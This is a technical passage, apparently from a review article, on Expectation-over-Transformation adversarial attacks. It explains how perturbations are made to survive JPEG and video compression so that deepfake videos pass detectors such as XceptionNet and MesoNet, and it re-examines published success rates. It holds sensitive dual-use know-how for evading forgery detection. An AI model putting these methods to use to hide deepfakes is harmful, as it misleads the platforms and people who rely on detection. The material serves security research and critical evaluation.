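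The attack then takes the sign of the smoothed gradient, so neighbouring pixels more often move in the same direction. This puts more of the perturbation's energy at low frequencies, where JPEG uses small quantisation steps, and the perturbation should lose less to chroma subsampling and resizing. It may survive compression better than an ordinary perturbation with the same budget, even if the attacker never models a codec. The derivation does not cover rounding, so experiments are needed to measure the size of any advantage.

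Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, use the result to avoid computing a gradient for every shift. Averaging over all shifts of up to 7 pixels along each axis would take 225 gradients per step. They compute only the gradient for the unshifted image and blur it with a 15×15 filter. Larger shifts usually get lower weights so that the perturbation still works on the unshifted image. In their examples, larger filters give visibly smoother perturbations.

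The shortcut assumes that a real network has almost the same gradient at the shifted image as at the original. Dong and colleagues tested this by shifting 1,000 images by up to 10 pixels, and found that the average loss of four networks changed smoothly and only slightly. This supports the assumption only indirectly, because two images can have similar losses but quite different gradients. Sampling real shifts, as EOT does, avoids the assumption but takes more computation.

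*Improving the Robustness of Adversarial Attacks Using an Affine-Invariant Gradient Estimator* (2021) extends the blurring to rotation and scaling by working in polar coordinates, where a rotation becomes a shift in angle. But blurring can make a perturbation easier to see. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) reports noticeable textures, especially in smooth areas, and varies the filter across the image to reduce them.

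### Sampling error and computing cost

The attacker can compute the average gradient exactly when there are only two possible transformations, but there are too many combinations of size, crop and encoder setting to do this for all of them, so the attacker averages over K random samples instead. Ye and colleagues show that the expected squared error of this averaged gradient is V/K, where V is the variance of the gradient across transformations. Halving the typical error therefore requires four times as many samples.

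The two-pixel detector shows where the error does harm. The gradient for the first pixel is 6 or 2.5, so a single sample always gives the right sign. For the second pixel it is −1 or 2.5, and the sign of the sample average is sometimes wrong:

| Samples | Chance of the right sign for the second pixel |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 81% |
| 10 | 95% |
| 20 | 98% |

Extra samples matter for pixels whose gradients differ between transformations. Drawing new samples at each step also helps, because later steps can correct earlier errors if the steps are small.

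The number of samples an attack needs depends on how much the gradients vary. Ye and colleagues compared gradients for the same image under different random noise. For a classifier that simply received noisy images, the average cosine between two gradients was 0.43, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. If the gradients are about equally long, averaging five samples gives a squared error of about 27% of the true average gradient's squared length, and averaging twenty gives about 7%. Their trained defence reduced the cosine to 0.001, so the squared error with twenty samples would be about fifty times the true average's squared length. Measuring the cosine for a deepfake detector under random re-encodings would show how many samples an attacker needs there.

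Most published tests of K concern defences that randomise their input on purpose, so they probably overstate what ordinary compression requires:

- Ye and colleagues attacked their defence, without its final filtering stage, on small photographs with a budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 74.9% with 5 samples per step, 70.3% with 20 and 68.7% with 30.
- *DRIFT* (2025) tests a defence that applies random filters. Going from 5 samples to 20 lowered accuracy by about 6 points at a budget of 1/255 and by about 19 points at budgets of 4/255 to 8/255.
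- In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), five samples worked much better than one, while ten added little and greatly increased the running time.

EOT is hardly needed against some random transformations. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* finds that most randomised defences have too little randomness to withstand even an ordinary iterative attack.

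Sitawarin and colleagues studied gradient variance most closely. They attacked a classifier that applied random sequences of transformations, such as blurring, cropping and JPEG compression, to 20 copies of each image and averaged the predictions. For JPEG, they used Shin and Song's smooth approximation of the rounding. The classifier's accuracy on photographs from a ten-class subset of ImageNet was 89% without an attack. The table gives its accuracy under attack at a budget of 16/255, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

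| Steps | Samples per step | Standard EOT | Modified attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 82.3% | 80.7% |
| 200 | 10 | 73.4% | 66.1% |
| 800 | 10 | 71.7% | 58.3% |
| 200 | 5 | 74.8% | 70.7% |
| 200 | 20 | 76.1% | 62.5% |

The modified attack averages the logits of the copies, then computes a loss from the difference between logits. It also applies the transformations to all copies in the same order within each step. Standard EOT gained nothing from 20 samples, while the modified attack kept improving. The two attacks differ in three ways, and the table does not show how much each one contributes. The fixed order clearly matters, however, because in a separate comparison it lowered accuracy under standard EOT from 70.8% to 51.4%, even though it biased the gradient estimate.

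In that comparison, the variance of the gradient signs fell only from 0.97 to 0.94, but this small drop could explain the difference because agreement between samples doubled. Signs are +1 or −1, so complete disagreement gives a variance of 1. The gap between the variance and 1 measures agreement, and it rose from 0.03 to 0.06.

With two further changes, the attack reduced accuracy to 6.3%. The first gave more weight to gradients that bypass some of the network's layers. The second was momentum, which adds a share of the gradients from earlier steps to the current one and so averages over old samples with almost no extra computation. Momentum without the new loss reduced accuracy to 23%. A weak result with standard EOT may therefore be due more to the optimiser than to the robustness of the target.

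Averaging logits suits a system that averages its predictions over many copies. A detector that receives one re-encoded video does not do this, so a copy that passes as real by a wide margin cannot make up for another that fails. The margin loss, computed for each copy and then averaged, does not reward extra margin and may be the better match. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes this mismatch as a form of transfer, because the attacker optimises against an average system and then faces a single random draw. In its tests, averaging helped only a little more than optimising for one draw and applying the result to another.

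The stopping rule also needs to change. Hussain and colleagues stopped at the first flipped label, which is reasonable when the detector will receive exactly that frame, but under random transformations one success may be luck. When Sitawarin and colleagues tried AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that usually stop at the first misclassification, accuracy remained at 85.5%. Repeating a noisy attack many times and averaging the outcomes is not enough either. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) recommends averaging within each step instead, because an iterative attack needs a stable gradient to make progress.

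Each sample requires one forward and one backward pass through the detector. An attack with 100 steps and 10 samples per step therefore makes 1,000 pairs of passes per frame, or 300,000 for ten seconds of video at 30 frames per second, ten times as many as without EOT. For 3D objects, where each new pose takes a lot of computation, Athalye and colleagues averaged over 40 poses at each step but reused up to 80% of them from the previous step, so as few as 8 were new. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) cautions that unless the attacks being compared use the same number of transformed copies, a better result may come from extra copies rather than better transformations.

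### The 2018 experiments

Athalye and colleagues tested EOT on InceptionV3, an ImageNet classifier, and chose each target class at random. They measured success as the share of transformed views that the classifier assigned to the target class, averaged over the images or objects.

The experiment on flat images used the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. The transformation distribution combined scaling by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, rotation by up to 22.5 degrees either way, brightness changes, random noise and a shift to any position within the frame. The evaluation applied 1,000 new transformations from the same distribution to each finished image.

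For simulated objects, Athalye et al. used ten 3D models, including a barrel, a dog and a taxi, and computed textures for 20 target classes per model. They varied the camera distance, lighting, position, rotation and background colour. For each texture, they tried four values of λ and evaluated the selected result on 100 random poses.

Finally, they printed two objects in colour, a turtle meant to be classified as a rifle and a baseball meant to be classified as an espresso. The distribution also included camera noise, stronger changes in lighting and errors in the printed colours. They took 100 photographs of each object while walking around it and moving it about.

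| Test | Number attacked | Views of each | Target class | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat images | 1,000 | 1,000 | 96.4% | 0.9% |
| Simulated objects | 200 | 100 | 83.4% | 1.1% |
| Printed turtle | 1 | 100 | 82% | 2% |
| Printed baseball | 1 | 100 | 59% | 10% |

The classifier recognised the unaltered flat images in 70.0% of transformed views and the unaltered printed objects in every photograph, so the transformations alone do not account for the errors. When the attack missed its target class, the classifier usually still chose a wrong one. It labelled many of the remaining views of the turtle as a revolver or a holster. Results for the simulated objects had a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points, with a long tail of textures that worked much less often.

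These results are strong, since forcing one chosen class out of 1,000 is harder than changing the output of a detector with two labels. But Athalye and colleagues give no corresponding rates for perturbations computed without the averaging, so the experiments show that EOT works but not how much it adds. None of the distributions included compression, and the first two tests drew their transformations from the same distribution used in the optimisation. Only the photographs went beyond that distribution, and they covered just two objects.

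### Breadth against budget

A wider transformation distribution generally requires a larger perturbation. In an example from Athalye and colleagues, an image that must withstand only rotation by up to 30 degrees needs a smaller perturbation than one that must withstand rotation, shifts and rescaling together. For the two-pixel detector, if the label changes at a gain of 4, the ordinary attack needs an ε of 4/7 (0.57) for the untouched image, while EOT needs 4/5 (0.80), or 40% more, to cover both cases. If ε is fixed, a wider distribution lowers the attack's success rate instead.

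An attacker who optimises over every conceivable transformation may end up with a perturbation that works under none of them. Each transformation contributes its own gradient to the mean, and the more these gradients point in different directions, the more they cancel. In the extreme case, no perturbation can survive a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value, because nothing of the original image remains. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* likewise warns that excessively distorted copies may weaken the averaged gradient.

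A narrow distribution has the opposite drawback of leaving out more transformations, and Athalye and colleagues state that EOT gives no guarantee for those outside the chosen distribution. Their turtle was still classified as a rifle under very different lighting, which they took to suggest that a rough but wide model of the physical world can be enough. EOT can also fail on a transformation inside the distribution if that transformation is rare. In the two-pixel example, EOT raises the second pixel only if averaging has a probability above 2/7. At 10%, it makes the same choice as the ordinary attack and gains nothing when the platform averages the pixels.

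For video, the distribution must approximate the effects of an encoder whose settings the attacker can only estimate. Random blurring and resizing imitate the loss of fine detail, but they do not reproduce how the encoder copies blocks from the previous frame or varies its rounding with the picture. Some later attacks learn the distribution instead of fixing it by hand, but the learned distribution may still not cover the platform's encoder.

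## Tests on deepfake videos

Hussain and colleagues applied EOT to deepfake videos in the same study as the gradient-sign attack described earlier. They presented the study at WACV, a computer vision conference, in January 2021. The EOT perturbations survived compression much better than the plain attack's, but they were also about three times larger, and larger perturbations tend to survive better however they are computed.

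The test videos came from FaceForensics++. For each of its four forgery methods, Hussain and colleagues attacked 70 fake videos containing 29,764 frames in total. DeepFakes and FaceSwap replace a person's face, while Face2Face and NeuralTextures keep the face and change its expression. The two main detectors, XceptionNet and the more compact MesoNet, classify each frame separately, and the attack success rate is the share of attacked frames classified as real. Without an attack, XceptionNet's accuracy was 92 to 98%, depending on the forgery method, and MesoNet's was 77 to 90%.

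### Four random changes, but no codec

At each step, the EOT attack averages the margin loss over 12 altered copies of the face, three for each kind of change:

| Change | Range |
|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | Filter 3 to 7 pixels wide, standard deviation 5 to 10 |
| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation 0.01 to 0.02 of the full range, or about 3 to 5 levels |
| Shift | Up to 20 pixels along each axis |
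| Shrinking and enlarging again | By a factor of 2 to 5 |

The attack uses the same step size (1/255) and budget (16/255) as the plain attack. It stops when it succeeds under the sampled transformations, or after 100 steps.

Some of these changes are harsher than they look. The blur is almost a plain average because its standard deviation is so large for its filter width. Even at the edge of a 7-pixel filter, the weights are at least 84% of the central one along each axis. Shrinking by a factor of 5 leaves a 300-pixel face only 60 pixels wide. A perturbation needs fairly coarse patterns to succeed on such copies.

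MJPEG and H.264 both round frequency coefficients, which none of the four changes does, so both lie outside the transformation distribution. The tests therefore show how well adversarial examples made with EOT survive a kind of damage EOT did not model. Hussain and colleagues did not test the four changes separately, so it is unclear which of them helped.

### Results with full access to the detector

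| Detector | Attack | Mean perturbation size | Success, uncompressed | Success after MJPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XceptionNet | Plain | 0.004 | 99.85% | 58.46% |
| XceptionNet | EOT | 0.013 | 99.91% | 98.23% |
| MesoNet | Plain | 0.007 | 98.15% | 92.72% |
| MesoNet | EOT | 0.025 | 99.67% | 99.50% |

Size here means the largest change to any pixel value in a frame, averaged over the frames, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A size of 0.004 is one level out of 255, and 0.013 is about 3.3 levels.

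In the paper's text, the EOT rates after MJPEG are 98.07% for XceptionNet and 99.83% for MesoNet. The averages in the tables are safer to use because they match the rows for the four forgery methods.

Against XceptionNet, compression undid about two fifths of the plain attack's success but hardly any of the EOT attack's. Against MesoNet, the plain attack lost only five points under compression, so EOT had much less room to improve on it.

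The XceptionNet average also combines very different results for different forgery methods. After MJPEG compression, the plain attack still worked on 95.10% of NeuralTextures frames, but on only 43 to 53% of frames for each of the other methods. NeuralTextures fakes were already the hardest to recognise before the attack, so compression alone may have caused the detector to classify many of them as real. Hussain and colleagues give no rate for fakes that were compressed but not perturbed, so the effect of compression cannot be separated from that of the attack. This missing control affects both attacks, so the difference between them is more trustworthy than either rate on its own.

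### Perturbations of equal size

The EOT perturbations were larger partly because of the stopping rule. The plain attack stops as soon as the unaltered face crop passes as real, usually after one step. The EOT attack continues until it succeeds under the random changes as well, and each further step can add another 1/255 to the perturbation.

To separate the averaging from the size, Hussain and colleagues made a matched-distortion comparison, in which both attacks had a mean size of 0.008, or two levels. They do not name the detector, but the plain attack's success rates on uncompressed video are identical to those for XceptionNet in the main results. Together, the two sets of results give four success rates after MJPEG:

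| Forgery method | Plain, 0.004 | Plain, 0.008 | EOT, 0.008 | EOT, full size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFakes | 43.11% | 60.36% | 75.06% | 98.71% |
| Face2Face | 52.50% | 80.69% | 90.20% | 99.00% |
| FaceSwap | 43.13% | 59.63% | 76.12% | 95.33% |
| NeuralTextures | 95.10% | 98.08% | 98.48% | 99.89% |
| Average | 58.46% | 74.69% | 84.96% | 98.23% |

The headline gain, from 58.46% to 98.23%, is 39.8 points. Doubling the size of the plain perturbation accounts for 16.2 of them. Switching to EOT at the same size adds 10.3, and increasing the EOT perturbation to its full size, 0.013 on average, adds the last 13.3. By this count, about a quarter of the gain comes from EOT and three quarters from larger perturbations.

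The split would differ at another size. Hussain and colleagues did not run the plain attack at 0.013, where it would presumably do at least as well as at 0.008. If so, EOT's advantage at that size is at most 23.5 points and could be much smaller.

The ten-point gain is still useful because, at a perturbation size of 0.008, EOT cut the share of frames that the detector caught by two fifths, from 25.3% to 15.0%. The gain was between 9.5 and 16.5 points for three of the forgery methods. For NeuralTextures it was only 0.4 points, because the plain attack already worked on 98% of the frames.

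However, Hussain and colleagues do not explain how they increased the plain attack's perturbation to 0.008, which weakens the comparison. Once the label flips, the margin loss and its gradient are zero, so extra steps alone would not enlarge the perturbation. If the team scaled up a perturbation that only just crossed the decision boundary, the plain attack was weaker than it could have been. A fairer comparison would use Carlini and Wagner's parameter κ to keep optimising the plain attack past that boundary, which would show whether EOT adds anything beyond a larger margin.

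Equal size also does not mean equal visibility, since the coarser EOT patterns may be easier to see.

The difference between the headline and equal-size figures has caused some confusion. UC San Diego's *Deepfake Detectors can be Defeated, Computer Scientists Show for the First Time* gives a success rate of 84.96% on compressed video but doesn't mention that this is for a size of 0.008.

### H.264

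For H.264, Hussain and colleagues tested only the white-box EOT attack, at quantisation parameters of 23, 30 and 40. At 40, the heaviest compression, XceptionNet still classified 80.39% of frames as real, and MesoNet classified 90.50% as real.

These rates are surprisingly high, because compression at this setting should remove most of a typical perturbation. A coefficient must reach 32 to survive on its own. In a 4×4 block, a perturbation that peaks at 3.3 levels, the average for XceptionNet, can produce a coefficient of at most about 13. For MesoNet, with an average peak of 6.4 levels, the limit is about 26.

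Compression may account for some of the fakes that passed as real, since heavy compression weakens XceptionNet even without an attack. The H.264 test shows that fakes with EOT perturbations can still pass as real after heavy compression. But it did not include unperturbed fakes or fakes with plain perturbations for comparison, so we can't tell how many pass because of the EOT perturbations, or whether EOT beats the plain attack under H.264.

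### Attacks that only query the detector

An attacker who cannot see the detector's weights has to estimate the gradient by trial and error. Hussain and colleagues did this with natural evolution strategies (NES). The attacker creates a pattern of random noise, adds a little of it to the face, runs the detector, and records the probability of "real". Then the attacker subtracts the same pattern from the original face and runs the detector again.

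Suppose the probability is 0.34 with the pattern added and 0.28 with it subtracted. The pattern points roughly in the direction that raises the probability, and its weight in the estimate is the difference, 0.06. Another pattern that gives 0.30 and 0.32 gets a weight of −0.02. The sum of many weighted patterns approximates the gradient.

To combine this with EOT, the attacker draws a random transformation tᵢ for each noise pattern uᵢ and applies it to both versions of the face before querying the detector:

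g = 1/(2nσ) · Σᵢ [ F(tᵢ(x + σuᵢ)) − F(tᵢ(x − σuᵢ)) ] · uᵢ

F is the probability of "real", σ is the strength of the noise and n is the number of patterns. Both versions in a pair go through the same transformation, so the difference between their scores comes from the noise pattern. If σ is small, the bracket is about 2σ times the slope of the score along uᵢ, measured through the transformation. Averaging over patterns and transformations then approximates the EOT gradient. The transformations do not have to be differentiable, so the attacker could include a real codec. Hussain and colleagues kept the same four transformations.

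The gradient estimate is very noisy. Hussain and colleagues used 20 noisy copies per step for the plain attack, in 10 mirrored pairs. For a face crop with 196,608 values and a detector that is close to linear, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is about √(10/196,608), or 0.007. The EOT version used 80 copies, which raises the cosine to about 0.014. Most of each step therefore doesn't help fool the detector, which probably explains why the perturbations were so much larger than in the white-box attack. Against MesoNet, the plain attack's perturbations were almost as large as the limit of 16/255 (0.063) allowed.

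| Detector | Attack | Mean perturbation size | Success, uncompressed | Success after MJPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XceptionNet | Plain | 0.045 | 94.73% | 63.69% |
| XceptionNet | EOT | 0.047 | 96.19% | 83.94% |
| MesoNet | Plain | 0.063 | 85.92% | 78.18% |
| MesoNet | EOT | 0.053 | 86.43% | 78.33% |

Here too the text doesn't match the tables. It gives 97.04% and 86.70% for the plain attack on uncompressed video, but averaging the tables' rows for the four forgery methods gives the figures above.

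For XceptionNet, the two perturbations are almost the same size, so size explains little of the 20-point gain after compression. The gain was largest for FaceSwap, where the success rate rose from 23.50% to 63.26%. The 20-point gain is a second estimate of what EOT adds, and is twice the white-box estimate. The EOT attack also used four times as many noisy copies per step, which may also have contributed to the gain. But on uncompressed video its success rate was only 1.5 points higher, which suggests that the random transformations mattered more than the extra copies.

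EOT left the attack's success rate against MesoNet almost unchanged, although it used a somewhat smaller perturbation. Compression lowered each attack's success rate by about 8 percentage points. Most of the failures were among the roughly 14% of frames that did not fool the detector even before compression, and robustness to compression does not help with those.

The plain attack needed an average of 985 queries per frame, and the EOT attack needed 2,153. For a ten-second video at 30 frames per second, the totals are about 300,000 and 650,000 queries, each returning an exact probability. Hussain and colleagues later acknowledged that a service could easily prevent such attacks by limiting queries.

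### A detector that takes seven frames at once

Hussain and colleagues also attacked NTechLab's 3D convolutional network, using 200 fake videos from the DFDC validation set. The attack's success rate is the share of seven-frame sequences that the network labels real. Without an attack, the network labeled 91.74% of the sequences fake.

| Access | Attack | Mean perturbation size | Success, uncompressed | Success after MJPEG |
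|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Plain | 0.037 | 100% | 77.67% |
| White-box | EOT | 0.059 | 100% | 100% |
| Queries only | Plain | 0.061 | 87.99% | 24.43% |
| Queries only | EOT | 0.062 | 88.21% | 51.02% |

This detector was harder to fool than XceptionNet. Even the plain white-box attack needed a perturbation of more than nine levels, compared with one for XceptionNet. With full access to the detector, EOT raised success after compression by 22 points, but its perturbation was 60% larger than the plain attack's and close to the maximum allowed. No test compared these two attacks at equal perturbation size.

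The query-based attacks come close to one, at 0.061 and 0.062. EOT doubled these attacks' success rate after compression, again with the help of more queries, but almost half of the sequences still failed to pass as real.

Prediction between frames should matter most for a detector that looks for patterns across frames. MJPEG does not use this kind of prediction, and Hussain and colleagues did not test this detector with H.264, which does.

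### The journal version

Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues extended the study in *Exposing Vulnerabilities of Deepfake Detection Systems with Robust Attacks* (2021), with co-authors from Facebook AI including Dolhansky and Bitton, who worked on the DFDC dataset. This journal version repeats the compression results almost unchanged, including the disagreement between text and tables. It reports the gain from 58% to 98% and the larger size of the EOT perturbations, but omits the equal-size comparison, so readers can't tell from it how much of the gain remains when the perturbations are the same size.

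The new experiments used four classifiers from the three winning DFDC teams, with 100 fake and 100 real videos. Besides hiding fakes, the attacks now also made detectors label real videos fake, which could help someone deny a real event. The main new finding was that EOT perturbations transferred better than plain ones, meaning they more often fooled detectors they had not been computed on. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) cites such results as evidence that transfer is a practical threat. All of these results are for uncompressed video, so they do not show whether a perturbation can both survive compression and fool a detector it was not computed on.

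It is unclear whether the success rates in these experiments count frames or videos. Hussain and colleagues define the success rate as a share of frames, but every rate in the tables for the four DFDC classifiers is a multiple of half a percentage point. This pattern would necessarily result from counting 200 videos but would be very unlikely if they had counted 30,300 frames.

They also computed universal perturbations, each a single pattern that the attacker can add to every frame of any video. They trained each pattern on 100 other videos with the same random transformations, and resized it to fit each face. With a budget of 40/255, every pattern fooled the detector it was trained against 100% of the time. That budget is two and a half times the one for ordinary frames, and they concede that the patterns are easier to see.

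A universal perturbation might survive video compression well, because it barely changes between frames when the face is still. But these tests also used only uncompressed video.

### From frames to shared videos

The per-frame rates limit how many whole videos would pass, if all videos are equally long and a video passes when more than half of its frames pass. With the full-size EOT attack, XceptionNet caught 1.77% of the compressed frames, so at most 3.5% of the videos could fail. With the equal-size EOT attack, it caught 15.04% of the frames, so up to 30% of the videos could fail. With the original plain attack, up to 83% could fail.

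A detector that instead flags a video because of a few highly suspicious frames might still catch most of the fakes. The videos average 425 frames, and 1.77% of those is seven or eight frames.

The large number of frames also makes the results look more precise than they are. Frames from the same video closely resemble one another, so each forgery method contributes at most 70 independent examples. Hussain and colleagues give no margins of error. The gap between 58% and 98% is too wide for this to matter much, but an error estimate calculated by video would help in judging the 10-point difference at equal size.

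The researchers compressed all the videos in their own tests and uploaded none, so no platform changed the resolution and no second face tracker drew a slightly different box. They also do not state the JPEG quality used for MJPEG, so it is unclear how severe that test was. Their claim that the attack is a real-world threat because shared videos are usually compressed rests on these simulations.

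Hussain and colleagues promised in the conference paper to release their code on publication. UC San Diego reported that they had declined to do so to keep the code from hostile parties, so repeating the work would take some effort.

### Later tests on newer detectors

XceptionNet and MesoNet were strong detectors when FaceForensics++ appeared in 2019, but they are now old. There is no known replication of the EOT comparison on current video detectors, though more recent work covers parts of the question.

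Ordinary sharing can weaken detectors even without an adversarial perturbation. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) simulated sharing by converting videos from VP9 to H.264, halving their resolution, lowering the frame rate to 8 per second and adding a news badge. As these changes accumulated, multimodal language models fine-tuned as detectors increasingly labelled all videos as real.

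Other studies test attacks and compression separately. *Beyond Generator-Specific Shortcuts* (2026) tested a detector called FORGE against white-box attacks in one experiment and H.264 compression in another. The attacks changed the network's internal representation of the video instead of the video's pixels, so they produced no altered video to compress.

In *Exposing and Mitigating Temporal Attack in Deepfake Video Detection*, Gu, Shao and colleagues (2026) instead altered how the brightness of small patches of the face varies over time, by splitting the variations into frequencies and suppressing selected bands. In tests of nine detectors on lightly compressed FaceForensics++ videos, this lowered the AUC by up to 41% for recurrent networks, 37% for convolutional ones and 31% for transformers. The method required no gradients from the detector. Gu and colleagues point out that re-encoding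 also disturbs these frequencies, so detectors that analyse several frames may have a weakness that a frame-by-frame test would miss.

Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) ran the closest later test of attacks under compression in *CivicBench*, using fully AI-generated political videos instead of altered faces. They computed perturbations of 1, 2 or 4 levels without EOT, kept those that succeeded, and compressed the resulting clips. One condition used H.264 at a CRF of 23, the encoder's default. The other imitated a platform's processing by scaling the clip to a height of 360 pixels, encoding it at a CRF of 28 and enlarging it again. STREAM is a published detector that analyses the compressed video stream, and Tau-Anchor is their own detector, which they trained on attacked clips.

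| Successful attacks | Still working after default H.264 | Still working after simulated platform |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes that passed STREAM | 74% | 45% |
| Real clips that STREAM flagged as fake | 53% | 20% |
| Fakes that passed Tau-Anchor | 84% | 14% |

These are percentages of the clips on which the attack had worked before compression. Unlike the 2021 study, this one includes a control, in which default H.264 made STREAM miss 19% of the same generated clips without any perturbation. Even if all of these are among the 74%, the perturbation accounts for at least 55 percentage points. Many ordinary perturbations can thus survive a single mild encoding, but resizing combined with stronger compression is considerably more damaging.

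The order of operations was not quite realistic, though. Cakiroglu and colleagues sampled and resized 11 frames for the detector, perturbed them, and then compressed them. A real platform would compress the whole video before the detector sampled and resized it.

They also ran an attack through the simulated platform. It altered random square patches and kept a change only if it moved the detector's score after compression toward the wrong label, with 1,000 queries for each limit on the size of the changes. With changes of up to 4 levels, STREAM flagged 38% of the attacked real clips as fake. Against Tau-Anchor, the attack hid none of 34 fakes and caused no false alarms beyond those from compression alone. The simulated platform always used the same settings, so the experiment did not test the uncertainty about settings that EOT is meant to handle by averaging.

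## Computing gradients through JPEG and video codecs

The obvious way to make a perturbation survive compression is to include the codec among the transformations that EOT samples. Hussain and colleagues instead used stand-ins such as blur. A real codec is difficult to include because it rounds values, and the gradient of rounding is zero almost everywhere.

In the earlier JPEG example, the finest pattern has a coefficient of 16.6 and a quantisation step of 99. The encoder divides the coefficient by the step, gets 0.168 and rounds it to zero. A coefficient of 17 or 30 would also round to zero, so the gradient is zero. At 49.5 the decoded value jumps to 99, and the gradient is undefined there.

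Averaging over random encoder settings does not fix the zero gradients caused by rounding. Suppose the quantization step is equally likely to lie anywhere between 20 and 60. A coefficient of 16.6 then rounds to a nonzero value about a third of the time, and the decoded value averages about 9. Raising the coefficient to 20 raises that average to 15, which gives the attacker a good reason to raise it. But the gradient is zero for every sampled step, so the mean of the sampled gradients is also zero. EOT relies on the gradient of an average being equal to the average of the gradients, which is not true for functions that change only in jumps.

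Besides rounding, an H.264 encoder makes discrete choices, such as how to divide and predict each macroblock and which motion vector to use. A tiny change to a pixel normally doesn't affect these choices, but a slightly larger one can change them and so alter the whole block at once.

### Four substitutes for the missing gradient

The attacker can replace the codec with ordinary operations that remove similar detail, such as blurring and resizing. Alternatively, the attacker can keep JPEG's structure and replace only the rounding with a function that has a slope. Shin and Song proposed the best-known one in 2017:

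r(x) = round(x) + (x − round(x))³

where x is the coefficient divided by the step. A related function uses a sine wave, x − sin(2πx)/(2π). The straight-through estimator rounds exactly when computing the output and then, when computing gradients, treats the rounding as if it had left the value unchanged. The remaining option is to train a neural network to imitate the codec and differentiate through the network.

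The table shows the effect of each of these, except the network, on the fine pattern and on the slow wave from the same example, which has a coefficient of 23 and a step of 11. The network is left out because its behaviour depends on its training. The slope is the change in the decoded coefficient for each unit of change in the original one. The blur works horizontally and vertically, each time giving a pixel a weight of one half and its two neighbours a quarter each.

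| | Fine pattern, decoded | Slope | Slow wave, decoded | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real JPEG | 0 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| Blur | 0.02 | 0.001 | 22.1 | 0.96 |
| Cubic rounding | 0.5 | 0.08 | 22.0 | 0.02 |
| Sine rounding | 2.9 | 0.51 | 22.1 | 0.16 |
| Straight-through | 0 | 1 | 22 | 1 |

Blur is the crudest of these approximations, but it is the only one whose gradient strongly favours the wave that survives compression. This may be why Hussain and colleagues' perturbations held up so well under a codec they had never modelled. Blur misrepresents scale because it shrinks a pattern by the same factor however strong the pattern is, whereas JPEG deletes a fine pattern if its strength is below a threshold and can double it if it is just above. Blur also treats a smooth cheek and a patterned shirt alike, so an attacker who relies on it cannot exploit image coefficients that are already close to a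 threshold.

Cubic rounding stays very close to real JPEG, but its slope depends on how far the coefficient is from the nearest multiple of the step. In the table, the fine pattern that JPEG will erase therefore gets a steeper slope than the slow wave. The slopes make more sense over a whole photograph, because low-frequency coefficients are spread fairly evenly between the multiples, where the cubic's slope averages one quarter, while high-frequency coefficients cluster near zero, where the slope almost vanishes. The average is only a quarter because the function jumps from 0.125 to 0.875 halfway between two multiples, and the gradient does not include that jump.

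If the image was previously saved with the same quantization steps and block grid, nearly all its coefficients lie close to multiples of the steps, where the cubic is almost flat. An attack that starts with no perturbation then receives hardly any gradient through the JPEG layer. Sine rounding has the same weakness, but it has no jumps, and its slope averages 1 where the coefficients are evenly spread, which matches the average effect of real rounding there. Its output is less accurate, however, at 2.9 instead of 0 for the fine pattern.

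With the straight-through estimator, the loss is exact, so it can be used to check whether the compressed frame fools the detector and to decide when to stop the attack. The gradient is much less informative. In the backward pass, the division by the quantisation step cancels the multiplication by it, and the DCT cancels its inverse. Apart from the effects of chroma averaging and pixel clipping, the detector's gradient at the compressed frame passes unchanged to the original frame. The backward pass doesn't use the table of quantisation steps, so it doesn't directly favour frequencies that survive compression. The optimiser may keep strengthening the fine pattern and use up the L∞ budget on it without ever reaching the threshold.

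### Which approximation works best for JPEG

Aneja, Markhasin and Nießner (2021) compared several kinds of rounding in *TAFIM*. They trained a network to add protective perturbations to face photographs, so that an image-manipulation model would return a plain white picture instead of an altered face. They used an approximate JPEG during training and real JPEG in the tests. Sine rounding worked best, and a hybrid that rounds exactly in the output but uses the sine's slope in the gradient came close. This order fits the average slopes worked out above, but the comparison covers a single manipulation task, appears only as a graph without figures for the gaps, and omits the plain straight-through estimator.

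Aneja and colleagues found that perturbations from a network trained at JPEG quality 80 did poorly at quality 30. They got better results by drawing a random quality at each training step. This is EOT with JPEG in the transformation distribution, and a differentiable approximation of JPEG makes it possible.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)*, preferred the cubic. On 1,000 photographs, it matched real JPEG more closely at every quality setting than a Fourier series, which adds up sine waves to approximate the rounding. This does not contradict *TAFIM*, because the two sine formulas differ. The first wave in the Fourier series is twice as large as the one Aneja and colleagues used. Used alone, it would give a slope of −1 at every multiple of the step, so the gradient would point the wrong way. Liu, Zhou and colleagues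 also judged the formulas by how closely the output matched real JPEG, while Aneja and colleagues judged them by how well the finished perturbations worked.

### Imitating a social network

Platforms do more to photographs than compress them. According to the account Liu and colleagues summarise, Facebook converts the format, shrinks images larger than 2,048 pixels, applies an enhancement filter whose details outsiders can't easily determine, and saves the result as a JPEG. The quality setting varies, but it was usually 92 for their uploads.

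To capture the unknown steps, they made 3,000 adversarial images, uploaded them, downloaded the platform's versions and trained a network on the pairs. The network predicts what the platform adds to or removes from the image, and a cubic JPEG layer at the platform's most common quality follows it. Call the whole simulation G. The attack then maximises

λ · loss(x′) + (1 − λ) · loss(G(x′))

where x′ is the perturbed image and the loss grows as the classifier moves away from the correct label. This is EOT with just two transformations, "not shared" with probability λ and "shared" with probability 1 − λ.

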